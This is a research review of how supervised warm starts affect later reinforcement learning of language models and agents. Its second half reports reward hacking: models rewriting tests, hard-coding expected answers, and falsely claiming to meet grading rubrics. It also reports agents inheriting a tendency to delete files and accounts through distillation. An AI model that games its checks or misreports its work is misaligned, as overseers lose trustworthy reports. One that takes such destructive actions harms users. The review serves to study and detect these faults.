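In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. The tasks were single-turn mathematics, and stronger reasoning models had written the example solutions, so the warm start was a form of distillation. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, pass@1 after SFT explained 43% of the variance in pass@1 after RL, a correlation of about 0.66. The warm start with the higher pass@1 therefore usually scored better after RL too, but with many exceptions.

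Some exceptions came from repeating the data. Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct's score before RL kept improving for up to four passes over the examples, but its score after RL levelled off at two passes. Eight passes took four times as much training as two, and gave a better score before RL but a clearly worse one afterwards. In most experiments, though, two passes over half the examples gave better scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

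Pass@1 was also misleading when models were trained on the shortest examples. It rose faster than with a random selection, but the models finished lower after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but learns less from them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning could have the same problem, because a model's own successes are even closer to its existing output, but this study didn't test that.

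With Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuning on every set of examples raised the score substantially before RL. After RL, however, most sets led to a score no higher than direct RL, and some led to a clearly lower one. The two sets that helped both included the longest solutions. The better of the two combined the 10,000 longest with the 10,000 shortest, so short examples aren't harmful in every mixture.

### Two better predictors

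Kang and colleagues set aside some of the SFT examples and measured the model's loss on them after training. As training repeated the same data, pass@1 kept rising, but the held-out loss eventually rose too, a sign of memorisation. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL.

They also measured pass@64. To reduce noise, they made $n = 256$ attempts at each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random $k = 64$ of the attempts would include at least one of them:

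$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@64 of 44%.

An example shows why these measurements can disagree with pass@1. Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only by method A and the other 40% only by method B, and each held-out example uses the method that works for its problem. One policy can't yet distinguish the two types of problem and picks A 60% of the time. Another has had more SFT and picks A 99% of the time.

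| | Picks A 60% of the time | Picks A 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 52% | 60% |
| Pass@16 | Nearly 100% | 66% |
| Held-out loss on the choice of method | 0.67 nats | 1.85 nats |

The second policy has the higher pass@1, but it now almost never uses B. RL could teach the first policy which problems need which method, but the second would rarely produce the successes with B that it needs to learn from.

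Kang and colleagues tested each predictor by fitting a straight line to some of the warm starts and predicting the final scores of the rest. The table shows what share of the variance in those scores the predictions explained.

| What differed between warm starts | Model | Warm starts | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
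| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12 | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Both new predictors also ranked the warm starts better, with rank correlations of at least 0.90, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1. Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because it can't compare warm starts built from different datasets. A model usually has a lower loss on examples that resemble its own training set, whether or not it is better prepared for RL.

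Although the whole project was large, each row is based on 17 warm starts or fewer, and the estimates for Mistral in the second row are especially uncertain. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores hardly varied. The predictors therefore worked for models whose warm start affected their final scores, and engineers can't know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

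There is a theoretical reason to expect coverage to matter. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a result by Foster and colleagues for RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on moving away from the starting policy. Finding a near-optimal policy takes a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

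where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. If the best policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is at least 1,000. With a maximum reward of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the other term is about 485 million, so the starting policy's coverage determines the bound.

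A higher pass@1 after SFT can even predict worse results in RL. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 after SFT and the highest pass@10 during RL, within one family of models. Kang and colleagues found a positive correlation, but they were predicting pass@1, which depends less on variety than pass@10 does. The same paper cautions that pass@k at large k measures whether a model can ever solve a problem, not how reliably it does so.

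### How short is too short

Yuan and Xie tested how short the warm start could be. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve Sudoku one move at a time without writing out any reasoning, and saved checkpoints after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the SFT steps. They then ran the same RL from each checkpoint, with a reward of 1 for a finished puzzle. From the 21% checkpoint, the reward stayed at zero throughout RL.

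At the 43% checkpoint, the result depended on what the agent saw before each move. The reward began to rise for a version that saw only the current board. A version that also saw every earlier board and move learned more slowly and finished slightly lower, though more SFT closed that gap. A third version saw the first board and a list of moves, so it had to work out the current board, and its reward stayed at zero. Even with all of the SFT, this moves-only version never reached the reward that the current-board version reached from the 43% checkpoint. Showing an agent the current state clearly can therefore reduce the amount of SFT it needs.

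RL after a brief warm start can also score far below SFT alone. On Futoshiki, another number puzzle, a moves-only Qwen3-4B scored 0.1% after a brief warm start and RL. The same design scored 57.9% in a separate experiment with SFT alone.

The study also provides a counterexample to judging a warm start by pass@k. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

| What the agent saw | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@128 after SFT | Pass@1 after RL |
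|---|---|---|---|
| First board and moves | 0.5% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Current board | 0.2% | 14% | 89.7% |
| All boards and moves | 0.6% | 41% | 43.6% |

The version with the lowest pass@128 finished far ahead of the others. Pass@k measures a policy's ability before reinforcement learning, but an agent that can apply what it learns on one board to every similar board will improve faster during training. This rules out using pass@k to choose between different agent designs. It is still consistent with the results of Kang and colleagues, who compared warm starts of the same model on the same kind of input.

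The Sokoban result also casts doubt on fixed thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says in a code example that RL will probably fail if pass@1 is below 5% and will struggle if pass@8 is below 20%. The current-board agent was well below both thresholds and still learned to solve most puzzles. Wei and colleagues' web agent passed the first threshold, with a pass@1 of 6.1%, but direct RL made it slightly worse.

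### How long is too long

Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained DataMind, an agent that answers questions about data files by writing Python or SQL. The larger model DeepSeek-V3.1 made three attempts at each question, and the researchers kept a trajectory only if a judging model found that the three answers agreed. Further checks on format, length and language left 11,707 trajectories. There was no answer key, so a mistake repeated in all three attempts could pass.

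The researchers fine-tuned 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder for different numbers of passes and then ran RL from each checkpoint. RL added less after more passes, for both sizes of model. But the checkpoints that scored higher before RL still finished higher, so the smaller gain didn't mean that longer SFT had done any harm. The final score is

$$\text{score after RL} = \text{score after SFT} + \text{gain from RL}.$$

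If longer SFT raises the score before RL from 40 to 60 but reduces the gain from RL from 25 to 10 points, the final score still rises from 65 to 70. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports that stronger fine-tuned models gained less from RL, and attributes this to their having fewer errors left to correct.

Unlike DataMind, *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found that a weaker warm-started agent can finish ahead. It trained agents to navigate between screens, starting RL from checkpoints after one to five passes of SFT. The one-pass agent started with a lower reward but learned faster and ended with the highest reward of the five. The results may differ because DataMind's agents had much more to learn from their demonstrations. DataMind's 7B model started at 11.3% and had to handle several file formats and two programming languages, so extra passes may still have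 been teaching it useful skills.

Work on mathematics has found that SFT before RL can be too short or too long. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), switching to RL early limited the final score to 80.7, while ten times as much SFT on the same large dataset raised the limit to 84.0. On a smaller set of easy problems, heavy overfitting lowered the limit sharply. The paper recommends switching after the loss on held-out examples levels off but before it rises. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trains a 3B model on wireless-engineering problems, started RL from an intermediate SFT checkpoint because the final one performed noticeably worse.

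However, overfitting isn't always harmful. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints of one SFT run. Results after RL improved sharply once the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, and fitting the data much more closely than that didn't hurt them.

The switch from SFT to RL can also be gradual. Qiao and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}.$$

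The first test used the 7B model without a warm start. With direct RL ($\gamma = 0$), the reward fell almost steadily. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it rose unevenly and then collapsed. With $\gamma$ fixed at a high value, the reward rose briefly and then declined as entropy collapsed, because the agent kept imitating the same trajectories. Training was stable when $\gamma$ fell gradually from 0.9 to 0.05.

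| Training of the 7B model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| SFT | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| Direct RL | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then RL | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| SFT, then both losses with falling $\gamma$ | 68.1% | 79.1% |

Direct RL and SFT followed by RL both collapsed easily, so their scores come from the best checkpoints of many attempts. After the warm start, RL alone raised the agent's score by less than one point. Most of the remaining benefit came from continuing SFT during RL and gradually phasing it out, which suggests that switching abruptly from SFT to RL was part of the problem.

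### What the demonstrations contain

Warm starts of the same length can prepare a policy very differently. *ASTER* trains an agent built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to solve competition mathematics with Python. Warm starts on public datasets consisting mostly of trajectories with one or two tool calls did no better than direct RL. A third warm start did better than direct RL, using 45,000 trajectories by GPT-OSS-20B that ended in a correct answer and in which every tool call ran without error.

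The researchers then split this set by number of tool calls, trained on each part, and ran the same RL afterward. The 4,000 trajectories with at least nine calls gave the best final accuracy, followed by the full set, the 37,000 with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. The agent trained on at least nine calls also kept the highest entropy during RL. This is consistent with InfoAgent, where training on short trajectories led to too little searching.

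The set with many calls was also by far the smallest. If the model trained on each set for the six passes the paper describes, it received about 190 updates on this set and more than 1,000 on each of the others. The small set's advantage could therefore come partly from a shorter warm start. But the length of the warm start can't explain the whole ranking, because the set with at most one call had fewer updates than the full set and still finished last.

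Anyone judging this warm start by the models' scores after SFT would have rejected it. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 4B model scored 72.7% originally, 54.6% after SFT on the 4,000 trajectories and 85.0% after RL. A 1.7B model fell from 38.3% to 19.0% after SFT, then rose to 59.6% after RL.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, found no such advantage for demonstrations with many tool calls. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, to answer questions about images using one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs code. They compared three warm starts, each using 2,000 trajectories from public collections. Of these, 1,500 used tools, and the other 500, which were the same in all three sets, contained direct answers. The tool-using trajectories had one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in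 the third.

Hu and colleagues kept the total number of tokens about equal, so the reasoning before each call got shorter as the number of calls rose. It averaged 623 tokens in the set with one call, 302 in the middle set and 161 in the set with at least four. The experiment thus varied the number of calls and the amount of reasoning per call together. The same RL, which rewarded only correct answers, followed each warm start.

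| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Tools on, after SFT | Tools on, after RL | Tools off, after SFT | Tools off, after RL | Attempts that used a tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% | 67.7% | 59.7% | 67.7% | 75% |
| Two or three | 47.4% | 67.7% | 62.1% | 70.6% | 21% |
| Four or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 63.5% | 68.9% | 5% |

With tools on, the warm starts were 16 points apart before RL and 1.4 points apart afterwards. The model trained on four or more calls caught up largely because it stopped using its tools. After SFT it scored 20 points higher without tools than with them, so RL could raise its reward by reducing tool use. Hu and colleagues derive the same formula here as for searching and guessing, with tool use in place of searching. The final models score similarly but behave very differently, which would matter to a team that wants to use the agent on harder tasks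 where tools are essential.

The idealised model of RL also predicts that a policy that starts out more accurate on a given question will always stay more accurate on it, because the log-odds of success grow at the same rate for every policy. If the same were true of average accuracy, the weakest warm start would have reached only about 52% by the time the strongest reached 67.7%. In the experiment, the weakest reached 66.2%, so the gap after SFT overstated the real difference between the starting points.

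To test the role of reasoning, Hu and colleagues returned to the set with four or more calls. They chose the tool-using trajectories with the most reasoning before each call, added some of the direct answers, and trained on these 320 trajectories for four passes instead of one. The score after RL rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection of the same size gave 66.7%, and one that also matched the sources, tools, number of calls and lengths gave 68.4%. In a separate test, they cut about half of the reasoning before each call without changing the calls themselves, and the score fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. Retraining alone can change the score by about a point, but training on more reasoning gave the higher score in each of these comparisons.

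The findings of *ASTER* and *PRIOR* are compatible. *ASTER* let demonstrations with many tool calls run longer than the others, so each call could come with plenty of reasoning. Its problems also involve long calculations that Python helps with. In *PRIOR*, extra calls displaced reasoning, and the model often answered the questions better without tools.

### Checking with graded rewards

Pass@k needs a verifier that gives a yes or no, but many agents write reports that receive a graded score. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, use reward@k instead, which is the expected best reward among $k$ attempts. If the rewards of $n$ attempts are sorted from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, then for each task

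$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} w_i\,r_{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts in which $r_{(i)}$ is the best reward. For four attempts with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, reward@1 is the mean, 0.53, and reward@2 is 0.72. If every reward is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass@k.

Thomson is a model for legal, tax and journalistic work that Thomson Reuters built from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. Its warm start used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, and Thomson's warm start added an SFT loss on the better one. Chen and colleagues tested the result on tasks from the later RL stage that they had kept out of the warm start. Reward@k was higher after DPO at every k they measured and in all four groups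 of tasks, including summarisation and citation quality in research reports. They conclude that the warm start improved single attempts without narrowing the policy.

A rising reward@k curve is weaker evidence of variety when a judging model supplies the rewards. If 16 attempts are equally good but the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 above the average. Comparing two checkpoints at the same k is safer, since the noise raises both. Chen and colleagues measure this noise by having the judge score the same response repeatedly. But they don't report running RL from other checkpoints, so their check doesn't show that a higher reward@k leads to a better agent.

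### A test to run before RL

These results suggest saving several checkpoints during SFT, including one from before the end of the first pass, and comparing them with the original model on held-out tasks from the set intended for RL. The comparison would use the same prompt, sampling temperature, tools and turn limit as RL. Limits on tool use can change which agent scores higher. In *ASTER*, an agent trained with up to 50 tool calls beat one trained with up to ten when both could make 256 calls at test time (83.0% against 77.7%), but lost when they could make only two (32.3% against 51.5%).

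| Measurement | Warning sign | Evidence that it predicts results after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | It rises as SFT continues | Mathematics only |
| Pass@k or reward@k at large k | Another checkpoint from the same agent design scores higher | Mathematics for pass@k; none for reward@k |
| Share of groups with both successes and failures | Close to zero | Follows from how GRPO works, but these studies didn't rank checkpoints by it |
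| Score with tools on and off | Much higher with tools off | *PRIOR*, on one model |
| Reward in a short RL run | It stays at zero | Sudoku, on one model |

Engineers can compute most of these figures from the same rollouts. For instance, the share of mixed groups is pass@k at the RL group size minus the chance that every attempt in a group succeeds. They can drop any checkpoint that does worse than another on both pass@1 and pass@k, then start trial RL runs from the two or three that remain. These runs shouldn't be too short, because the agent that finished with the highest reward in *GUI Exploration Lab* began with a lower one.

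Sampling 64 attempts at each of 200 tasks from four checkpoints takes 51,200 rollouts, about 13% of the number FactAgent used for RL. Sixteen attempts per task would take a quarter as many rollouts but would miss more of the rare solutions. With 200 tasks, a pass@k near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between checkpoints are unreliable.

Held-out loss is the measurement most likely to work less well for agents than for mathematics. Loss on a teacher's demonstrations doesn't measure how the agent copes after its own mistakes. It also averages over thousands of routine tokens, while success may depend on a few decisions. A proper test of held-out loss would run RL to a plateau from many checkpoints of one agent, as Kang and colleagues did for mathematics. Some warm starts would use the agent's own successes and others a teacher's. If a team can run RL only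 once, one or two passes of SFT is a reasonable default, provided the checkpoint already earns some reward on the RL tasks.

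## Can the warm start pass on faults that reinforcement learning then amplifies?

A warm start can teach a model to fool its verifier, and RL with the same verifier can then make this the model's usual behaviour. In one experiment, cheating in 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to cause this. Removing those examples prevented the problem, but in other experiments models have picked up faults from data that contained no visible examples of them. Nearly all the evidence comes from single-turn tasks.

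### From a false positive to a habit

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts truly succeed and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the filter keeps 100 real successes and 45 false ones, so 31% of the training set is false success. With a true success rate $p$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

The effect of RL on these 45 attempts depends on why they passed. If an unreliable test passed them at random, each would usually fail if repeated. Such attempts get an average reward of 0.05, against 1 for a real success, so RL mostly trains them away. But if all 45 used the same trick, such as overwriting the tests, the trick passes every time and gets the same reward as a real fix. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets reward by exploiting the verifier without doing the task as intended.

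The warm start changes how often RL encounters the trick. The original agent used it in 4.5% of attempts, and an agent that imitated the kept set exactly would use it in 31%. If honest attempts pass at a rate $s$ and the trick always passes, the earlier formula for searching and guessing gives an average push towards the trick of

$$x(1-x)(1-s),$$

where $x$ is the share of attempts that use it. Raising $x$ from 4.5% to 31% makes this push about five times as strong. A higher $s$ weakens it, but it disappears only when honest attempts never fail.

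### A warm start with 1.2% cheating

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this route from start to finish in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one Python file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the problem, rewrite the test so it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. The RL reward depended on whether the returned test passed and on formatting. The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, which let them count hacks exactly, but they did not use this result in training.

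OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 attempts for the warm start and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, as an ordinary outcome filter would. In fewer than 200 of these, o4-mini had cheated.

The researchers first ran direct RL on eight open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. After the warm start, two of those six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80% to 90% hacking during RL. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. Hacking was close to zero in every model when RL began, so a quick test of the fine-tuned checkpoints would have found little wrong.

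The demonstrations also seem to have influenced which hack RL reinforced. After the warm start and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through direct RL, changed the target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues then built warm starts of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of attempts with all three, but reached that rate sooner when the data contained more hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% of attempts with 5% hacks and at roughly half with 10% or 20%. All three Qwen2.5-3B rates are below the 60% that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached after direct RL. A warm start of mostly honest examples may therefore reduce hacking in a model that discovers the exploit unaided, although the paper doesn't draw this comparison.

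The last experiment used a warm start with every hack removed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed by the same RL with the same exploitable test. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model truly solved about 78% of problems, more than in any other variant. This model hadn't hacked under direct RL either, so the result shows that clean data doesn't teach the model to hack, but not that it would stop a model from finding the exploit during RL.

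The habit spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the original trick earned no credit, so the models hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests instead. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after the warm start and RL. These figures come from a judging model that agreed fairly well with human labels.

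### Answers written for the judge

A judging model can be easier to fool than a test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer health and science questions and scored them with rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth a set number of points. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, negative if it describes a fault, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge, Qwen3-32B, decides that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise.

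Wang and colleagues compared two warm starts that used the same larger teacher, which could see the rubric. For SFT, the teacher was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. It wrote four answers to each question, and the student imitated all of them. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers itself. Both students then went through the same kind of RL. These are the results on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions, after 600 steps of RL.

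| | SFT, then RL | On-policy distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Judge's original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The SFT-trained model said that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks for these claims. The distilled model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

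Wang and colleagues searched the answers for claims of success by keyword and had the same judge regrade the flagged ones, this time requiring it to quote supporting text and ignore such claims. Unflagged answers kept their scores, so the regrading would have missed any hack that the keywords didn't catch, in either model. The hack also weakened the training signal, because all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of the SFT-trained model's groups.

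The same problem took another form when the teacher was not told to maximise its score. The student learned to write outlines of what an answer should contain, such as "Provide a quantitative example", without supplying the content. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, which the student copied and RL then reinforced. That is plausible, but the hacking comparison has no direct RL run. SFT may have introduced the habit, or RL may tend to produce it even without SFT, and on-policy distillation may have prevented it.

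The difference was also much smaller on held-out questions, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer and ignored unsupported claims. The 3B student scored 0.682 with SFT and RL, against 0.735 with distillation and RL, and the 7B student scored 0.815 against 0.829. Direct RL scored 0.620 for the 3B student and 0.651 for the 7B, so even the warm start linked to hacking was better than none by this measure.

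On health questions, SFT and distillation brought Qwen2.5-3B to similar scores before RL, but SFT left it with lower entropy and RL then added less. Low entropy alone doesn't explain this. Sampling the teacher's answers more randomly for SFT raised the student's entropy, but its reward after 200 steps of RL was 0.709, compared with 0.711 without the change and 0.776 after distillation. Longer SFT lowered the scores on held-out questions that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reached after RL, while longer distillation did little harm. For the Llama model, SFT followed by RL scored 0.526, lower than the 0.602 from RL without a warm start.

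RL also collapsed more often after SFT. The reported SFT runs already include a safeguard that discards answers whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates them and the software that trains on them.

A further experiment in the same paper is closer to rejection sampling. The teacher wrote eight answers to each health question, and the student trained on the four that the judge scored highest, the four it scored lowest or a random four. After 300 steps of RL, the student's scores were similar whether it had trained on the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring answers. The experiment didn't measure hacking.

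These results apply only partly to agents whose training data passed an outcome check, because an agent that merely claims to have fixed a bug still fails the project's tests. The main SFT runs also had no filter, and the teacher wrote for the rubric from the start. The results apply more closely to agents that write for a judging model, such as Shao and colleagues' medical agent, whose filter scored arguments instead of answers. A filter could make the problem worse for such agents, since it would favour whatever persuades the judge.

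### When every kept answer is honest

A filter that removes every hack can still leave the reasoning that leads to hacks. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that included one incorrect test, which the model could pass only by adding a special case for it. The model did this 28% of the time when the system prompt urged it to pass the tests by any means.

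The researchers sampled ten answers per problem under this prompt, selected those without special cases, and removed any remaining hacks using a judging model and a manual check. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then deleted the encouragement to hack from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. Training on the same kind of data with the prompt unchanged reduced hacking.

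The cause is probably the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the kept examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training on the answers without their reasoning would test this explanation directly. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it. The effect also appeared partly in other models. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. But every model hacked more than it did when the original prompt stayed in place.

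The deleted prompt matters for a mathematical reason. If $x$ is the problem, $c$ the deleted instruction and $y$ an answer, the average SFT update before any filtering is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Training thus pulls the model towards behaving as if it had received the instruction. The filter removes the hacks that the instruction caused, but not its other effects. When the prompt stays the same and the model trains on its own samples, this pull averages to zero for the first update, so only the filtering changes the model.

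Engineers deliberately use the same mechanism when they sample with a worked example or a hint and delete it before training. The mechanism passes on unwanted instructions just as easily. A sampling prompt that puts heavy pressure on the agent to pass the tests could be a risk even if every kept trajectory is sound.

### Traits with no visible trace

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything but the numbers from its output. A student model trained on these lists came to prefer the same animal. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

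Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers about favourite animals, compared with 9% before training. With a different system prompt at test time, the figure was at most 20%. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

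*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply from 2026, found the effect with LoRA adapters of every size and with full fine-tuning, after adjusting the learning rate and using more data. Full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands of examples, and repeating a small set many times was a poor substitute for new examples. Most warm starts have only thousands of trajectories, but each is far longer than a list of numbers, so it is hard to say whether they contain enough data for the effect to appear.

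Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested the effect on agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as producing reports. They discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as words for deleting or wiping, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They then tested this student on ambiguous tasks where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving. For comparison, they trained a control student on the output of a teacher that had been trained on the same tasks with reversible actions.

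| | Original model | Control student | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn: chose a destructive action first | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Several turns: chose a destructive action first | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Several turns: destroyed something by the end | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The single-turn average covers three training runs whose rates ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen2.5-7B student, the rate rose less, from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three students had a lower rate than the original model.

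The filter itself may have passed on some of the information. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and in one run it left examples for only 22 of the 60 tasks. The pattern of missing tasks could reflect the teacher's bias even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any remaining plan. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in 14B and 32B models, where the filter kept most of the data.

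On-policy distillation doesn't stop faults from passing from teacher to student. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a teacher to give harmful answers, then used it to train a copy of the original model on harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of coherent but harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 57.6% with SFT on filtered answers, and to 67.2% with on-policy distillation. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing harmful student answers before each update made no difference. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less of the fault, about 25% by either method.

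This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. Their students may have copied tricks from the teacher's written answers, which on-policy distillation avoids, whereas Askin and colleagues' teacher had the fault throughout its token probabilities. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives another reason to think a teacher's probabilities pass on more than its text does. A student trained on unrelated word lists learned its teacher's skill at a numerical task when it matched the teacher's probabilities, but not when it trained on the words alone.

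Rewriting the data may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits survive faithful paraphrasing. It studies another remedy, a penalty on how far fine-tuning moves the student from its starting point.

None of these experiments on hidden traits included a later RL stage. RL could amplify an inherited preference for deletion if deleting things helped the agent pass its verifier, or remove it if deletion caused failures. This risk mainly concerns warm starts that use another model's data, because a model that trains on its own successes under an unchanged prompt has no separate teacher to inherit a trait from.

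### Which checks work?

One safeguard is to filter the data with a different verifier from the one used in RL. In the opening example, suppose a second verifier passes every real success and, independently of the first, 5% of failures. It would pass only about two of the 45 false successes, cutting their share of the data from 31% to 2%. The second verifier adds nothing if the same trick gets past both. Khalifa and colleagues tested a favourable version of this idea by filtering with an exact check and running RL with the exploitable test. A judging model like InfoFlow's second filter is easier to apply to other tasks, but its separate effect is unknown.

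Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalising hacks during RL. Every hack in their environment changed a file that should have stayed the same, so a simple file comparison could detect it. The penalty kept hacks below 20% of attempts and let the model keep improving at the real task. A strict instruction not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but the model stopped solving the problems altogether.

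An audit of the kept trajectories can miss rare hacks. If 1.2% of the trajectories are hacks, a random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 250 is needed for a 95% chance of containing at least one. The auditor also has to recognise the hack. Dang and colleagues added a judging model to their keyword filter, and the model removed one of 1,200 plans. The average rate of destructive choices didn't fall.

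*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that even a complete record of the prompts, responses and verifier labels from RL isn't enough to identify which passing answers are hacks. Engineers would also need some correct labels from another source, such as hidden tests run on a sample of the kept trajectories.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested rewards for the steps of an explanation, starting RL from a fine-tuned model that scored 0.731. With an exact check on the steps, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. With a reward for the outcome alone, 137 of 150 updates had no learning signal, and the score fell to 0.714. But when a weaker check tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, the model learned to pad its list. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the decision. Exact checks on steps are rarely available for agents,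 and a judging model can be a poor substitute, as Slinko and colleagues' critic was.

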